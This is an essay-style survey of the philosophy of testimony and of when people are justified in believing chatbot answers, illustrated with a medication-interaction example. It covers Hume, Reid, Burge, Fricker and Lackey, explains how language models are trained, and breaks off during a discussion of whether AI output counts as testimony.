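# When people are justified in believing what advanced AI systems tell them

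## What it means to take an AI's word for something

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from other people, in conversation or in print. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. The epistemology of testimony asks what makes it reasonable to believe something because somebody said it. David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposing answers in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still disagree.

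The question gained a new application in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. People now ask them questions they once took to a doctor, a reference book or a search engine. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask when and on what basis people should trust the information these systems provide. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asks whether an individual user should believe what she reads in the chat window without confirmation from another source. Magnus notes that taking someone at their word is trusting them in the everyday sense, so believing a chatbot's output would be trusting the chatbot.

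### Two medicines

Suppose a woman who takes a daily blood-pressure tablet gets a prescription for an antibiotic. She gives a chatbot the names of both medicines and asks whether she can safely take them together. The chatbot says that she can because the two do not interact, and it expresses no doubt.

Questions like this are common. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 used chatbots for at least one health purpose, and 22% used them for information about treatments. According to Gallup, 46% of Americans who had recently asked AI about health had used it to understand medication side effects. The confident tone is common too. In a study reported by Pharmacy Business, chatbots gave health answers with certainty and few caveats. Only 58% of those who asked AI about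 their physical health followed up with a doctor, according to polling in Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*.

Who could check the answer depends on the medicines and on the patient. With two common drugs, the woman can do it herself. The leaflet in the box lists medicines to avoid, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription will usually answer the question on the spot. When checking is this cheap, the philosophical dispute appears in its simplest form: may she believe the chatbot without checking, or does she need some independent reason to think it reliable? Answers she can check also let her build up a record. If she looks up twenty of them and finds all twenty correct, she has some evidence about the twenty-first. (Leaflets and pharmacists are also sources of testimony, which makes trouble for anyone who wants the evidence to come from somewhere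 else.)

Suppose a patient in intensive care is taking eight medicines at once. That was the median number among the 101 patients at a hospital in Bursa, Türkiye, in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026). The study compared ChatGPT-5's warnings with those of the UpToDate interaction checker, a subscription tool that the hospital pays for. The patient has no access to the checker and might not know what to do with its output if she had. A list of interactions also doesn't settle what she should take. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), which tested a psychiatric chatbot named MIND, concluded that most drug-interaction questions depend heavily on context and belong with a clinician. When only experts can check an answer, a lay user has to judge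 the source without being able to judge its answers. She also has to decide whether a source that is usually right should replace her own opinion or count as one consideration among others.

Some drug combinations have never been studied. Ceylan and colleagues point out that rule-based checkers may miss interactions between drugs whose combination is not in their databases, which is one reason they used UpToDate as a comparator and not as a final standard of truth. ChatGPT-5 produced 726 warnings of serious interactions, and 349 of them concerned pairs for which the checker listed no interaction. Most of those 349 were probably false alarms, but a missing database entry cannot prove that all of them were. If an AI system predicted from the chemistry of two new drugs that they were dangerous together, and no one had ever given both to a patient, a pharmacist could not confirm the prediction.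 People would need some reason to believe it other than a check of the claim itself, such as the system's record with other claims, a proof that a separate program can verify, or methods that let people oversee work they could not have done. Mathematics already has real examples of this problem in proofs that no human has read.

### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Testimony here means telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, whether or not in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* surveys stricter and looser definitions. C. A. J. Coady required that the speaker have the competence or credentials to state the matter truly, while Elizabeth Fricker set no limits on the subject or on the speaker's relation to it. Jennifer Lackey distinguished speaker testimony, which requires a reasonable intention to convey information,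 from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying information. A chatbot's answer looks like testimony to its reader, but whether it is testimony is disputed, because there may be no speaker with intentions behind it.

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments and heard every colleague endorse them. The physicist's belief was justified but false. Likewise, if the woman has checked the chatbot against leaflets many times and found it accurate, she may be justified in believing an answer that is mistaken. Her neighbour, who settles the same question by tossing a coin, may form a true belief without any justification for it.

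Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true and justified belief, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. A chatbot that answered "yes, that is safe" to every pair of medicines would be right about many pairs. A user who had good grounds for trusting it, and who asked only about harmless pairs, would be in the same position as the person reading the clock.

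A defeater is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each of the two main kinds. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her there are no sheep there. She now has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think her belief is false. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and then the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor now has an undercutting defeater. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

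Both kinds can apply to the chatbot's answer about the medicines. Suppose the woman reads in the antibiotic's leaflet that she must not combine it with her blood-pressure tablet. That rebuts the answer. Suppose instead she learns that the chatbot answered without looking anything up, and that its training text seldom records dangers of this sort. That undercuts the answer, because it removes her reason to think the combination safe without giving her any new reason to think it harmful.

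The second discovery is plausible. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared how often Wikipedia articles and abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research, name the conditions that each of 574 drugs treats and the conditions that make it dangerous. For the same drug, the odds that the text named a benefit were about twice the odds that it named a danger. The study did not examine interactions between drugs, so it bears on the woman's question only by analogy. If a similar gap exists for interactions, the absence of a warning in the training text is poor evidence of safety.

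Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If a pharmacist explained that the leaflet was out of date, the user would regain some justification for believing the original answer.

### Believing an answer and acting on it

People often act on claims they do not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly describes belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case. Jackson (2020) defines acceptance as acting as if something were true. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another, even when the person does not believe it.

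If the chatbot had answered that the two medicines are dangerous together, the woman could have put off the first antibiotic dose for an hour and called the pharmacist. This would be reasonable even if she didn't believe the warning, because it might be right and an hour's delay would do little harm. (Delay is more harmful when the infection is serious, which changes the calculation.) But if she takes both tablets because the chatbot's answer was "yes", she is relying on that answer being true, and she bears the harm if it is false. So a source can be good enough to prompt a precaution and still fall well short of justifying belief. For the same reason, surveys of how many people use or heed AI health advice do not measure how many believe it.

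### How an AI system comes to state something

Whether the woman's belief is justified may depend on what produced the answer, and much of the case for and against trusting AI depends on how developers build these systems. They do so in several stages, some of which encourage different behaviour from others.

Developers begin by training a model to predict text. At each point in a huge collection of documents, the model assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that did come next. After many of these adjustments, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, because such information helps with prediction. But this stage selects for plausible text, so a true statement gets a high probability if the documents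 repeat it and a low one if they contradict it or leave it out.

Rayeed and colleagues saw the effect of the gaps when they tested five versions of one open model, Qwen2.5, on multiple-choice questions. From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy on what a drug treats rose by 18.3 percentage points, while accuracy on who must avoid it rose by only 5.0. This is the pattern we would expect if a model learns best what its training texts mention most. These models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

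Magnus argues that prediction also makes an expert style a much less reliable sign of expertise. People who can write like a physicist have usually picked up some physics, so readers take the style as evidence of knowledge. But a model trained to continue text can acquire the style without the knowledge.

A model at this point continues documents but does not dependably answer questions, so developers train it further, partly on human ratings. Usually, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This training favours answers that raters approve of, and their approval is a good guide to truth when they know the subject or look it up. A rater who knows no pharmacology may well prefer a crisp, reassuring answer to a hesitant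 one full of conditions. Some human feedback does not concern accuracy. Magnus, for example, mentions workers in Kenya whom OpenAI hired through a subcontractor to tag offensive passages. Developers also use other AI models as judges, giving them a written list of criteria, or rubric. Marchal and colleagues note that this extends training to subjects where no automatic check exists. The criteria may include accuracy, but the result then depends on how well the judging model can recognise it.

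Training on automatically checked tasks comes closest to selecting for truth. The developer sets a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests, and a program rewards the model only when its result passes, however elegant the answer is. This selects for answers that pass the check, which are reliably right only if the check is good. A developer could include drug interactions by turning a database into quiz questions, but the model would then learn to agree with the database, including its omissions. No automatic check exists for whether two medicines are safe for a particular patient, given her kidney function and other prescriptions. Only testing can show how far habits learned on checkable problems carry over to questions like that.

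Finally, many current systems can search the web, open documents, query databases or run calculations before they answer. The software adds the results to the model's input, and the model uses the combined input to produce its answer. These tools need not change the model's weights, but they can tie the answer to a source that somebody has checked. When Rayeed and colleagues directed safety questions to official US drug labels, accuracy rose by 15.8 points on questions where the label stated the relevant fact. The weak point is finding the right evidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports accuracy of 73.5% from memory and 94.1% when the researchers supplied clean evidence, but only 76% to 78% when the systems had to find the evidence themselves. A link to the right label would help the woman with the two medicines more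 than confident phrasing would, but only if she opened it.

Reductionists hold that she may believe the answer only if she has positive reasons to think its source is reliable, and that those reasons can't come from testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that a person may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it, though they framed this rule for human speakers. Both agree that she would no longer be justified in believing the answer once she had read the leaflet's warning, but they disagree about what she needs to be justified before she opens the box.

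## Two accounts of why we may believe other people

*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) introduces the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists with a conversation like this one. A man asks a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. He has never heard of it, so she tells him that it is in Washington State and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. He has no particular evidence about whether she is trustworthy. An anti-reductionist would say he can reasonably just believe her, while a reductionist would say he should suspend judgment until he has some reason to think she is sincere and well informed.

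The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each side's condition in a standard form. According to reductionists, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if:

- (a) the hearer has positive reasons for thinking the speaker's testimony reliable, and those reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony; and
- (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

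Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if (b) is met, even if (a) is not. Neither side requires the hearer to prove that the speaker is right.

The names come from a further claim about the source of justification. Reductionists think the justification we get from testimony reduces to the kinds we get from perception, memory and inference. On this view, the man hears the woman speak, remembers that people have usually been right about such things, and infers that she is probably right too. Anti-reductionists think testimony is a basic source of justification, as most philosophers think perception is.

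### Hume's appeal to experience

In *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume argued that we learn to trust testimony through experience. He held that we cannot discover by thought alone that one kind of event goes with another. We learn that fire burns, for example, by repeatedly finding that it does. Likewise, nothing in the idea of a report guarantees that it matches the facts. We believe witnesses, he wrote, "because we are accustomed to find a conformity between" testimony and reality.

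On this account, trust comes in degrees. A hundred favourable observations against fifty contrary ones leave us in doubt, while a hundred against one give us fairly strong assurance. Hume also thought we should trust witnesses less when they contradict each other, are few in number, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too violently. Most of these reasons still sound sensible. The content of the report matters too. Hume thought an Indian prince reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first accounts of frost, even though they were true, because nothing in his experience resembled it.

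According to global reductionism, the broadest version of this position, a hearer needs positive reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer reasons that most people say true things, so the friend probably has a puppy.

C. A. J. Coady raised two objections, both about where the middle premise could come from. Suppose I check whether Alice usually tells the truth by asking Bob. I then need a reason to trust Bob. If I ask Carly about him, I need a reason to trust her too, so I must either go back to Alice, which is circular, or ask a fourth person, and so on without end. Hume's wording is open to this objection because he rested our trust on "our observation" of how truthful people are. If "our" means all of humanity, the observations are plentiful, but each of us knows about nearly all of them only through other people's reports.

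If "our" means one person's own observations, the argument is no longer circular, but Coady's other objection applies. To confirm first-hand that testimony is reliable, a hearer would have to check a great many facts about history, medicine, biology and everything else people talk about, and nobody has the time or equipment to do that. A global reductionist would then have to say that we are rarely justified in believing anyone, which is hard to accept.

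A reductionist could reply that a hearer needs to check only a sample of reports, but the reports that an ordinary person can check are not a random sample. They concern everyday matters, such as the weather or whether the shop is open, and their accuracy is weak evidence about reports on the causes of the First World War. Elizabeth Fricker makes a closely related objection to global reductionism, which is that testimony covers such different subjects that its general reliability is little guide to whether a particular report is true. For example, most people are very reliable about their own taste in music but much less so about politics.

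A better reply to the circularity objection uses probability. Owen, Sobel and Alvin Goldman have all argued along these lines that hearers can acquire positive reasons for accepting testimony. The following example is simpler than their analyses, but it shows how a hearer could get evidence of reliability without checking any report against the facts.

Suppose a visitor knows that her hotel is on one of ten streets. She thinks it equally likely that the townspeople give correct directions 90% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other streets, or that they name a street at random. She asks two people who have had no chance to confer, and both name the same street. If the townspeople are reliable, two of them will agree about 81% of the time, nearly always because both are right. If they answer at random, two of them will agree 10% of the time. The agreement therefore raises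 the probability that they are reliable from 50% to about 89%, and the probability that her hotel is on the street they named is now 90%. She can work this out without looking for the hotel or assuming that either person told the truth.

This breaks the circle only when the two answers are independent. If both people relied on the same outdated map, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people share a motive to mislead, as they might if everyone in a town sent visitors to a relative's guesthouse. Much of what we believe on testimony reaches us through a single chain of reports, so ten people who repeat it give us hardly more evidence than one.

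### Judging one speaker at a time

Local reductionists require the hearer to have reasons to think that this speaker is reliable, on this occasion and about this subject, rather than that testimony is reliable in general. The best-known defence of this view is Fricker's 1994 paper *Against Gullibility*, which opposes what she calls the presumptive right thesis. According to that thesis, a hearer may assume "without evidence, that the speaker is trustworthy" unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. Fricker argues instead that a competent hearer watches the speaker for signs of insincerity or ignorance. A hearer who watches and finds none has some evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, so she does not need a right to assume it.

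The local view avoids Coady's objections fairly easily. If a friend tells me about several new pets over the years, I can visit each time and see the animal for myself. I don't need anyone else to vouch for him, or any opinion about how truthful people are in general. I can also trust him about pets without trusting him about politics.

Young children are harder to fit in. A three-year-old believes her father when he says that the stove is hot, and most people would say that she is justified and even that she knows it. But she has not been alive long enough to have confirmed many of his statements, and she probably couldn't frame the thought that he is a reliable informant. If (a) is necessary, she is not justified. (The same objection applies to the global view, perhaps with more force.)

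Fricker later responded by requiring positive reasons only of adults. Children in the developmental phase may believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to. This gives the right result for the child and the stove. It also means that everyone begins life trusting by default, and adults never entirely stop relying on that early trust. They judge speakers using what they know about doctors, salesmen, uniforms and newspapers, much of which they were told as children.

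In another standard case, a traveller arrives in a foreign country and asks the first person she meets the way to her hotel. He says it is three blocks down the road. Most of us think she is justified in believing him, even though she knows almost nothing about him and very little about whether people in the area answer such questions honestly. Several anti-reductionists conclude that her justification cannot come from an inference about his reliability, because she has too little evidence to support one.

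Tim Kenyon replied that the traveller has more reason to believe the man than the description suggests. She may know nothing about him, but she can use information about the context. For example, she can see that he answered at once and pointed without looking around. Any resident could answer her question, and he seems to have nothing to gain from sending her the wrong way. If such reasons count, the traveller's belief is not a counterexample.

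Whether the traveller's reasons count depends on how strictly we read "ultimately" in (a). Her background knowledge about residents and directions mixes what she has seen with what people have told her, and she could not now separate the two. On a strict reading, her reasons fail the test because some trace back to testimony. But so do almost all the reasons any adult has for trusting anyone, so local reductionism would then make justified belief about as rare as global reductionism did. On a looser reading, her reasons pass, but then testimony is partly supporting testimony, which is what reductionists set out to avoid. A reductionist could look for a middle reading on which her own observations must provide most of the support, but it is difficult to say how anyone would measure that.

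A last objection, from psychology, is that people may be poor at noticing insincerity. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concluded from the experiments that monitoring speakers works no better than trusting them blindly. Dan Sperber, Paul Harris and others interpret the evidence differently.

### Reid's two dispositions

Unlike Hume, Thomas Reid argued that trust comes before experience, and that experience mostly teaches us to limit it. In his *Inquiry* of 1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he attributed this trust to two dispositions that God had planted in human nature and made to fit each other.

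The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth. Reid thought that people do lie, but that lying needs a motive and telling the truth does not. Even great liars, he wrote, speak the truth a hundred times for each lie. He compared speaking the truth to eating, which we would do from appetite even if it served no purpose, and lying to taking a nauseating medicine, which people do only to get something else. The principle of credulity is the hearer's matching tendency to believe what other people say.

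Reid supports the principle of credulity mainly with the observation that children believe everything until they meet with deceit, and adults learn to be suspicious of some speakers and subjects. If trust were a result of reasoning and experience, it would grow as children grow. Infants would believe nothing, and the most trusting people would be the oldest and shrewdest, since they would have found the most reasons for believing others.

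He added that without this disposition nobody could start learning. A child learning a language has to expect people to keep using the same words for the same things. No promise could give her that expectation, because she would first have to understand the promise and believe it. Adults would be little better off, since most could not find reasons for believing "the thousandth part of what is told them".

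Reid overstated some of this. He claimed that children "keep to truth invariably" until they are old enough for moral considerations to influence them, but young children sometimes lie. The larger problem is that he described how people form beliefs, while the dispute is about whether those beliefs are justified. A natural tendency can mislead people, as when they see faces in clouds.

Reid answered this by comparing testimony with the other ways we learn about the world. We go from a sensation to a belief about an object without first proving that our senses are reliable. We also expect fire to burn tomorrow because it burned yesterday, though Reid agreed with Hume that no argument establishes that the future will resemble the past. Reid called this expectation another instinct. If Reid was right, Hume's account of testimony already relies on an instinct that Hume could not justify, the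 one that takes us from past reports to future ones. An anti-reductionist can fairly ask why that instinct is an acceptable starting point when trust in other people is not.

A reductionist can find a reply in the same chapter. Reid conceded that nature never lies to us. When we misread natural signs, the fault is in our interpretation, but a human speaker can mislead us even when we understand every word. A source that can choose to deceive seems to call for caution that natural signs do not. And even if Reid were right about the principle of veracity, it would show only that speakers say what they think, and an honest person can be badly informed.

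### Burge's Acceptance Principle

In his 1993 paper *Content Preservation*, Tyler Burge tried to find a basis for default trust that did not depend on human instincts. According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything that somebody presents as true and that she can understand, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

"Entitled" is a technical word here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that Burge used "warrant" for whatever makes a belief a good route to truth, and divided it into two kinds. Justification, in his narrow sense, involves reasons that the believer can bring to mind, whereas entitlement does not, and the believer need not understand what gives it to her. The article compares entitlements to a citizen's right to vote, which she has whether or not she knows about it. In this sense, the three-year-old at the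 stove can be entitled to believe her father without having any thoughts about his reliability.

Burge argued for the principle in three steps.

1. Intelligible speech indicates thought. An utterance that makes a definite claim has to come from somewhere, and content of that kind presupposes a system of beliefs and intentions in contact with the world.
2. Thought indicates a rational source. A being with beliefs and intentions forms them, at least in part, for reasons.
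3. Rational sources present truth. A rational being has capacities such as perception, memory and reasoning, which give it mostly true beliefs in normal conditions and let it correct its mistakes. If it is behaving rationally, it doesn't make assertions about matters on which it is incompetent.

So if a statement is intelligible, that is some indication that it is true. The argument depends only on what speech, thought and reason are, not on how often people's statements have turned out to be true. Burge therefore took it to be a priori, meaning that its force doesn't come from sense experience. Hume had said that we cannot perceive this kind of connection between testimony and reality.

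For this entitlement, as Graham reads him, Burge requires that the hearer's capacity for understanding and accepting speech be working properly and be reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly those in which people acquire the capacity. It need not be reliable where the hearer happens to be, so someone who has wandered into a community of habitual liars keeps her entitlement until she has some reason to suspect them. Most of what she came to believe there would be false, but the same is true of a person with good eyesight in a room full of clever illusions.

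The last step is the obvious weak point, because rational people often have excellent reasons to lie. Batoon, in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, calls this the rational deception objection and develops the reply that it is never rational to assert a lie, a position with roots in Kant. Burge's own answer was more moderate. He accepted that a lie can be rational in the sense that it serves the liar's interests, but he held that reason also has the function of presenting truth regardless of anyone's interests, so a liar's reason works against one of its own functions. On this view, a hearer who has no sign that special interests are influencing the speaker may presume that the speaker's reason is working as it should.

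Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts this explanation of it. He agrees that one function of reason is to give each person true beliefs, whatever she would like to believe. A wife who talks herself out of believing plain evidence of her husband's affair is irrational in one important way, even if her marriage and happiness depend on doing so. But it does not follow, he argues, that reason also has the function of giving other people true beliefs. We do not believe things at will, but asserting is an action, and we choose actions by weighing practical reasons. A person who lies to prevent a great harm has weighed her reasons for and against lying, much as someone might weigh a nap against a walk in the park, and she can do this without any conflict within her reason.

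Graham further argues that even if reason did have the function of informing others, we could not conclude that it usually succeeds. Rabbits have a mechanism for detecting danger that may produce more false alarms than correct ones, but it survives because the occasional success outweighs the many false alarms. Graham also points out that much of what people tell us comes from what they have seen, so testimony can be reliable only if perception is. Burge once held that perception is necessarily reliable in normal conditions, but he gave up that view in 2003.

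### What Burge took back

Burge at first also concluded from his account that a hearer's own warrant for believing what somebody says can be purely a priori, a more startling claim that he later withdrew. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, illustrates the claim with Sally, who works out by reasoning that 65,537 is prime, and so knows it a priori, and then tells Rick. According to the early Burge, Rick can come to know it a priori too, simply by understanding and believing her.

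The natural objection is that Rick had to hear Sally say it, and hearing is sense experience. Burge replied that perception can trigger understanding without helping to justify the resulting belief. A student may need to see a diagram before she can follow a proof, but the proof is what justifies her belief in the theorem. Burge thought Sally's spoken words might play the same role for Rick as the diagram does for the student.

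Malmgren (2006), one of Burge's critics, argued in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that perceiving a speaker's words does contribute to the warrant for beliefs about what the speaker said, and that a priori knowledge by testimony is therefore impossible. Graham thinks that she misread part of Burge's argument, but by 2011 Burge had reached a similar conclusion through his own reasoning, holding that the warrant for beliefs based on testimony is "empirical, but barely empirical".

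His reason was that the conversation differs from the diagram. A student can misperceive a diagram and still grasp a valid proof, because her warrant depends on the proof in her own mind, not on what the teacher drew. But Rick has to hear Sally correctly to learn something from her. If he mishears "65,537" as "65,536", he has not learned what she told him. Accurate hearing is therefore part of the ability that makes his belief reliable, and a warrant that depends on accurate hearing is empirical.

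Burge's retreat was narrow. He kept the Acceptance Principle and the claim that the reliability of communication is based in the nature of reason. Rick has to rely on his hearing, but he still does not need evidence that Sally is a good source. The retreat therefore helps reductionists very little, since the dispute was always about whether hearers need evidence of that kind.

### The charge of gullibility

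Reductionists think that a right to believe people by default is a licence to be gullible. Suppose someone reads a claim by an anonymous blogger on a website she has never visited. She has no evidence that the blogger is unreliable, because she has no evidence about the blogger at all. If (b) is the only condition, she is justified in believing whatever the blogger wrote, which Fricker and others find plainly wrong.

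An anti-reductionist can reply that the example is badly described. Almost everyone who uses the internet knows that anonymous strangers post a lot of nonsense there, so the reader does have a reason for doubt, or defeater. The anti-reductionist can therefore agree that she should not believe the post. This is a reasonable answer about the blogger, and it explains why critics have looked for more unusual cases in which the reader has no relevant background knowledge, such as Jennifer Lackey's example of a notebook dropped by aliens.

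A different kind of hearer also supports the charge. Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes it. Quinn has no defeater, since nothing suggests that Kevin is lying. But he would have believed Kevin just as firmly despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. Arguably, he isn't justified in believing it either, because his lack of reasons for doubt counts for little if he could not have responded to one.

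Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson accept the lesson and add a requirement. A hearer must be on the lookout for defeaters, meaning that she would notice signs of trouble if there were any, but she does not have to find anything in the speaker's favour. Quinn does not meet this requirement. The man who hears about Spokane meets it if he would have become suspicious had the woman contradicted herself or placed the city in Belgium.

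This brings anti-reductionists much closer to Fricker, since both ask hearers to monitor speakers. They still disagree about what the monitoring does. For Fricker, a hearer who watches and sees nothing wrong acquires positive evidence of trustworthiness, and that evidence justifies her belief. For Goldberg and Henderson, monitoring preserves her default justification but doesn't supply it. In most ordinary conversations, the same hearers will be justified on both accounts. The accounts differ when a hearer is alert but has very little to monitor, as with a single typed sentence from an unknown source. Seeing no warning signs is poor evidence of trustworthiness if a liar would have shown none either, so on Fricker's account this hearer has almost nothing to justify her belief. On Goldberg and Henderson's account, she may still have her default justification.

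If people are bad at telling when others are lying, as Michaelian maintains, a demanding version of the alertness requirement would leave most hearers unjustified in believing what they are told, just as Fricker's requirement would. A lenient version, which requires only that hearers respond to glaring contradictions, is easy to meet but does less to answer the charge of gullibility.

### Lackey's middle view

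Lackey thinks each side makes justification depend entirely on either the hearer or the speaker. Reductionists require the hearer to have reasons strong enough to justify the belief by themselves. Anti-reductionists require almost nothing of the hearer. In Lackey's view, the hearer and the speaker must both contribute to the justification.

The hearer must have some positive reasons, not drawn from testimony, for thinking that the speaker is reliable on this occasion. These reasons can be much weaker than reductionists have supposed, and need only be good enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The speaker must also actually be a reliable reporter, whether or not the hearer could show it.

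This gives a plausible verdict about the traveller. Her thin evidence about the man in the street would not justify her belief by itself, but it makes asking him sensible. If he knows the area and answers honestly, his reliability supplies the rest of the justification. Quinn and the reader of the anonymous blog do not meet the requirement on the hearer. Lackey hopes that young children can meet it, since they can have weak reasons, but this is less clear. A three-year-old may have noticed that her father is usually right about what hurts, but a child who is only beginning to understand speech has had little chance to notice such patterns. Critics have objected more generally that mixed views inherit the old problems or bring in new ones.

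On Lackey's view, two people can have the same evidence and form the same true belief, yet only one of them may be justified. Suppose two equally careful travellers ask two equally pleasant strangers the way. One stranger has lived on the street for thirty years, while the other is confused about which town he is in but happens to point in the right direction. On her view, only the traveller who asked the resident is justified. This will seem unfair to someone who thinks justification depends on how well a person has handled her evidence, but natural to someone who thinks it depends on a good connection to the truth.

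Lackey has also argued that a speaker can be reliable without believing what she says. She imagines Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who does not believe in human evolution but faithfully teaches what the textbooks say about it. Her pupils can learn from her that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. On this view, learning from a speaker depends on the reliability of her statements, and her beliefs matter only because most people's statements follow their beliefs.

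### What speakers have to be like

Stella is an odd case. The older accounts assume that people, unlike her, normally say what they think, but differ over what keeps people doing so.

Hume thought we trust other people only because experience has shown that human nature includes a fairly good memory, an inclination to truth, a principle of probity, and shame at being caught in a falsehood. He gave a good deal of weight to shame, which makes lying unpleasant for the liar. To deserve full confidence, he thought, witnesses needed enough reputation "to have a great deal to lose" if they were caught lying, and the events they described had to be so public that somebody would detect a lie.

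Hume and Reid therefore agree about much of what people are like, but they disagree about whether a hearer must have learned this to be justified in believing a speaker. Reid thought that she need not, because speaker and hearer share a nature in which a tendency to tell the truth matches a tendency to believe. His account depends on this match, since a tendency to believe would be a liability in a creature whose informants did not tend to tell the truth.

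Burge's account is less demanding in one respect because, as Graham notes, it does not depend on the source being human and would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob. Burge himself later wrote about computer proofs. But his account still requires the source to have beliefs and reasons of its own, and to be sincere unless some special interest gets in the way. Fricker's account requires sincerity to be visible to some extent, since a hearer learns something by monitoring a speaker only if liars and ignorant people tend to give themselves away.

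The stranger who gives directions is a good test of these assumptions because he has almost nothing to lose by lying. The traveller will never find him again, and no one else will hear of it. Hume would have to rely on people's general inclination to tell the truth, which he thought experience had revealed. Reid would say that the man has no temptation to lie and will therefore tell her where the hotel is.

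## Whether an AI's answer is testimony or an instrument reading

Suppose the traveller asks her phone instead of the stranger, and a chatbot answers that her hotel is three blocks down the road. She understands the answer and believes it, just as she would have believed the stranger. Many philosophers would deny that she has received testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions about testifiers: they intend to tell us things, we can hold them responsible for what they say, and we can trust them in a sense that goes beyond expecting them to be right. On the usual view, people meet all three conditions and chatbots meet none.

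If that is correct, the chatbot's answer is more like a thermometer reading, and arguments about believing people may not apply to it. But philosophers dispute each of the assumptions, and some accounts of testimony don't rely on them.

### Intention

In standard testimony, a speaker deliberately passes a belief to somebody else. Elizabeth Fricker therefore calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", because they sound like a person making a statement when nobody is making one. She doesn't think this harms passengers, since those who discover that the voice is automated still have their reasons for believing that the train leaves from platform four.

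Even people can testify without intending to inform their readers. In Lackey's example, Sylvia Plath did not write her diaries for strangers, but strangers who bought them after her death can learn about her life from them. The diaries fit Lackey's definition of hearer testimony, which depends only on how the hearer reasonably takes the words. A chatbot's answer seems to fit it too, but Lackey excludes devices, holding that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives of many kinds.

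Plath's diaries are consistent with this claim. She did not intend to inform the public, but she meant something by each sentence. The example therefore counts against requiring that a writer address her readers, but not against requiring that the words come from a being with intentions.

It is harder to settle whether AI systems lack intentions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current systems have no genuine mental states, but notes that functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, could disagree. An AI agent that books a ticket, checks the confirmation and reports the platform number behaves much as if it intended to inform its user. A functionalist would need a further reason to deny that it had this intention.

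### Responsibility

Most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do, so any responsibility must lie with human beings. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this view implies that machines cannot testify, which most people have missed. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an action. A person who asserts that the house is on fire commits herself to defending the claim if challenged and to acting as though it were true. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running, so the child doesn't really mean it. If asserting a claim requires taking responsibility for it, and machines cannot take responsibility for anything, then machines cannot assert, and therefore cannot testify.

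Brandom also imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell, but the parrot has not described anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks. In their view, the outputs can justify a belief only if a person vouches for the machine, and otherwise they are "evidentially worthless". A hospital that gives its pharmacists an AI interaction checker has vouched for it in this sense. If a warning turns out to be wrong, "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification, even though nobody at the hospital may have been able to check it. Sparrow and Flenady call this problem the testimony gap.

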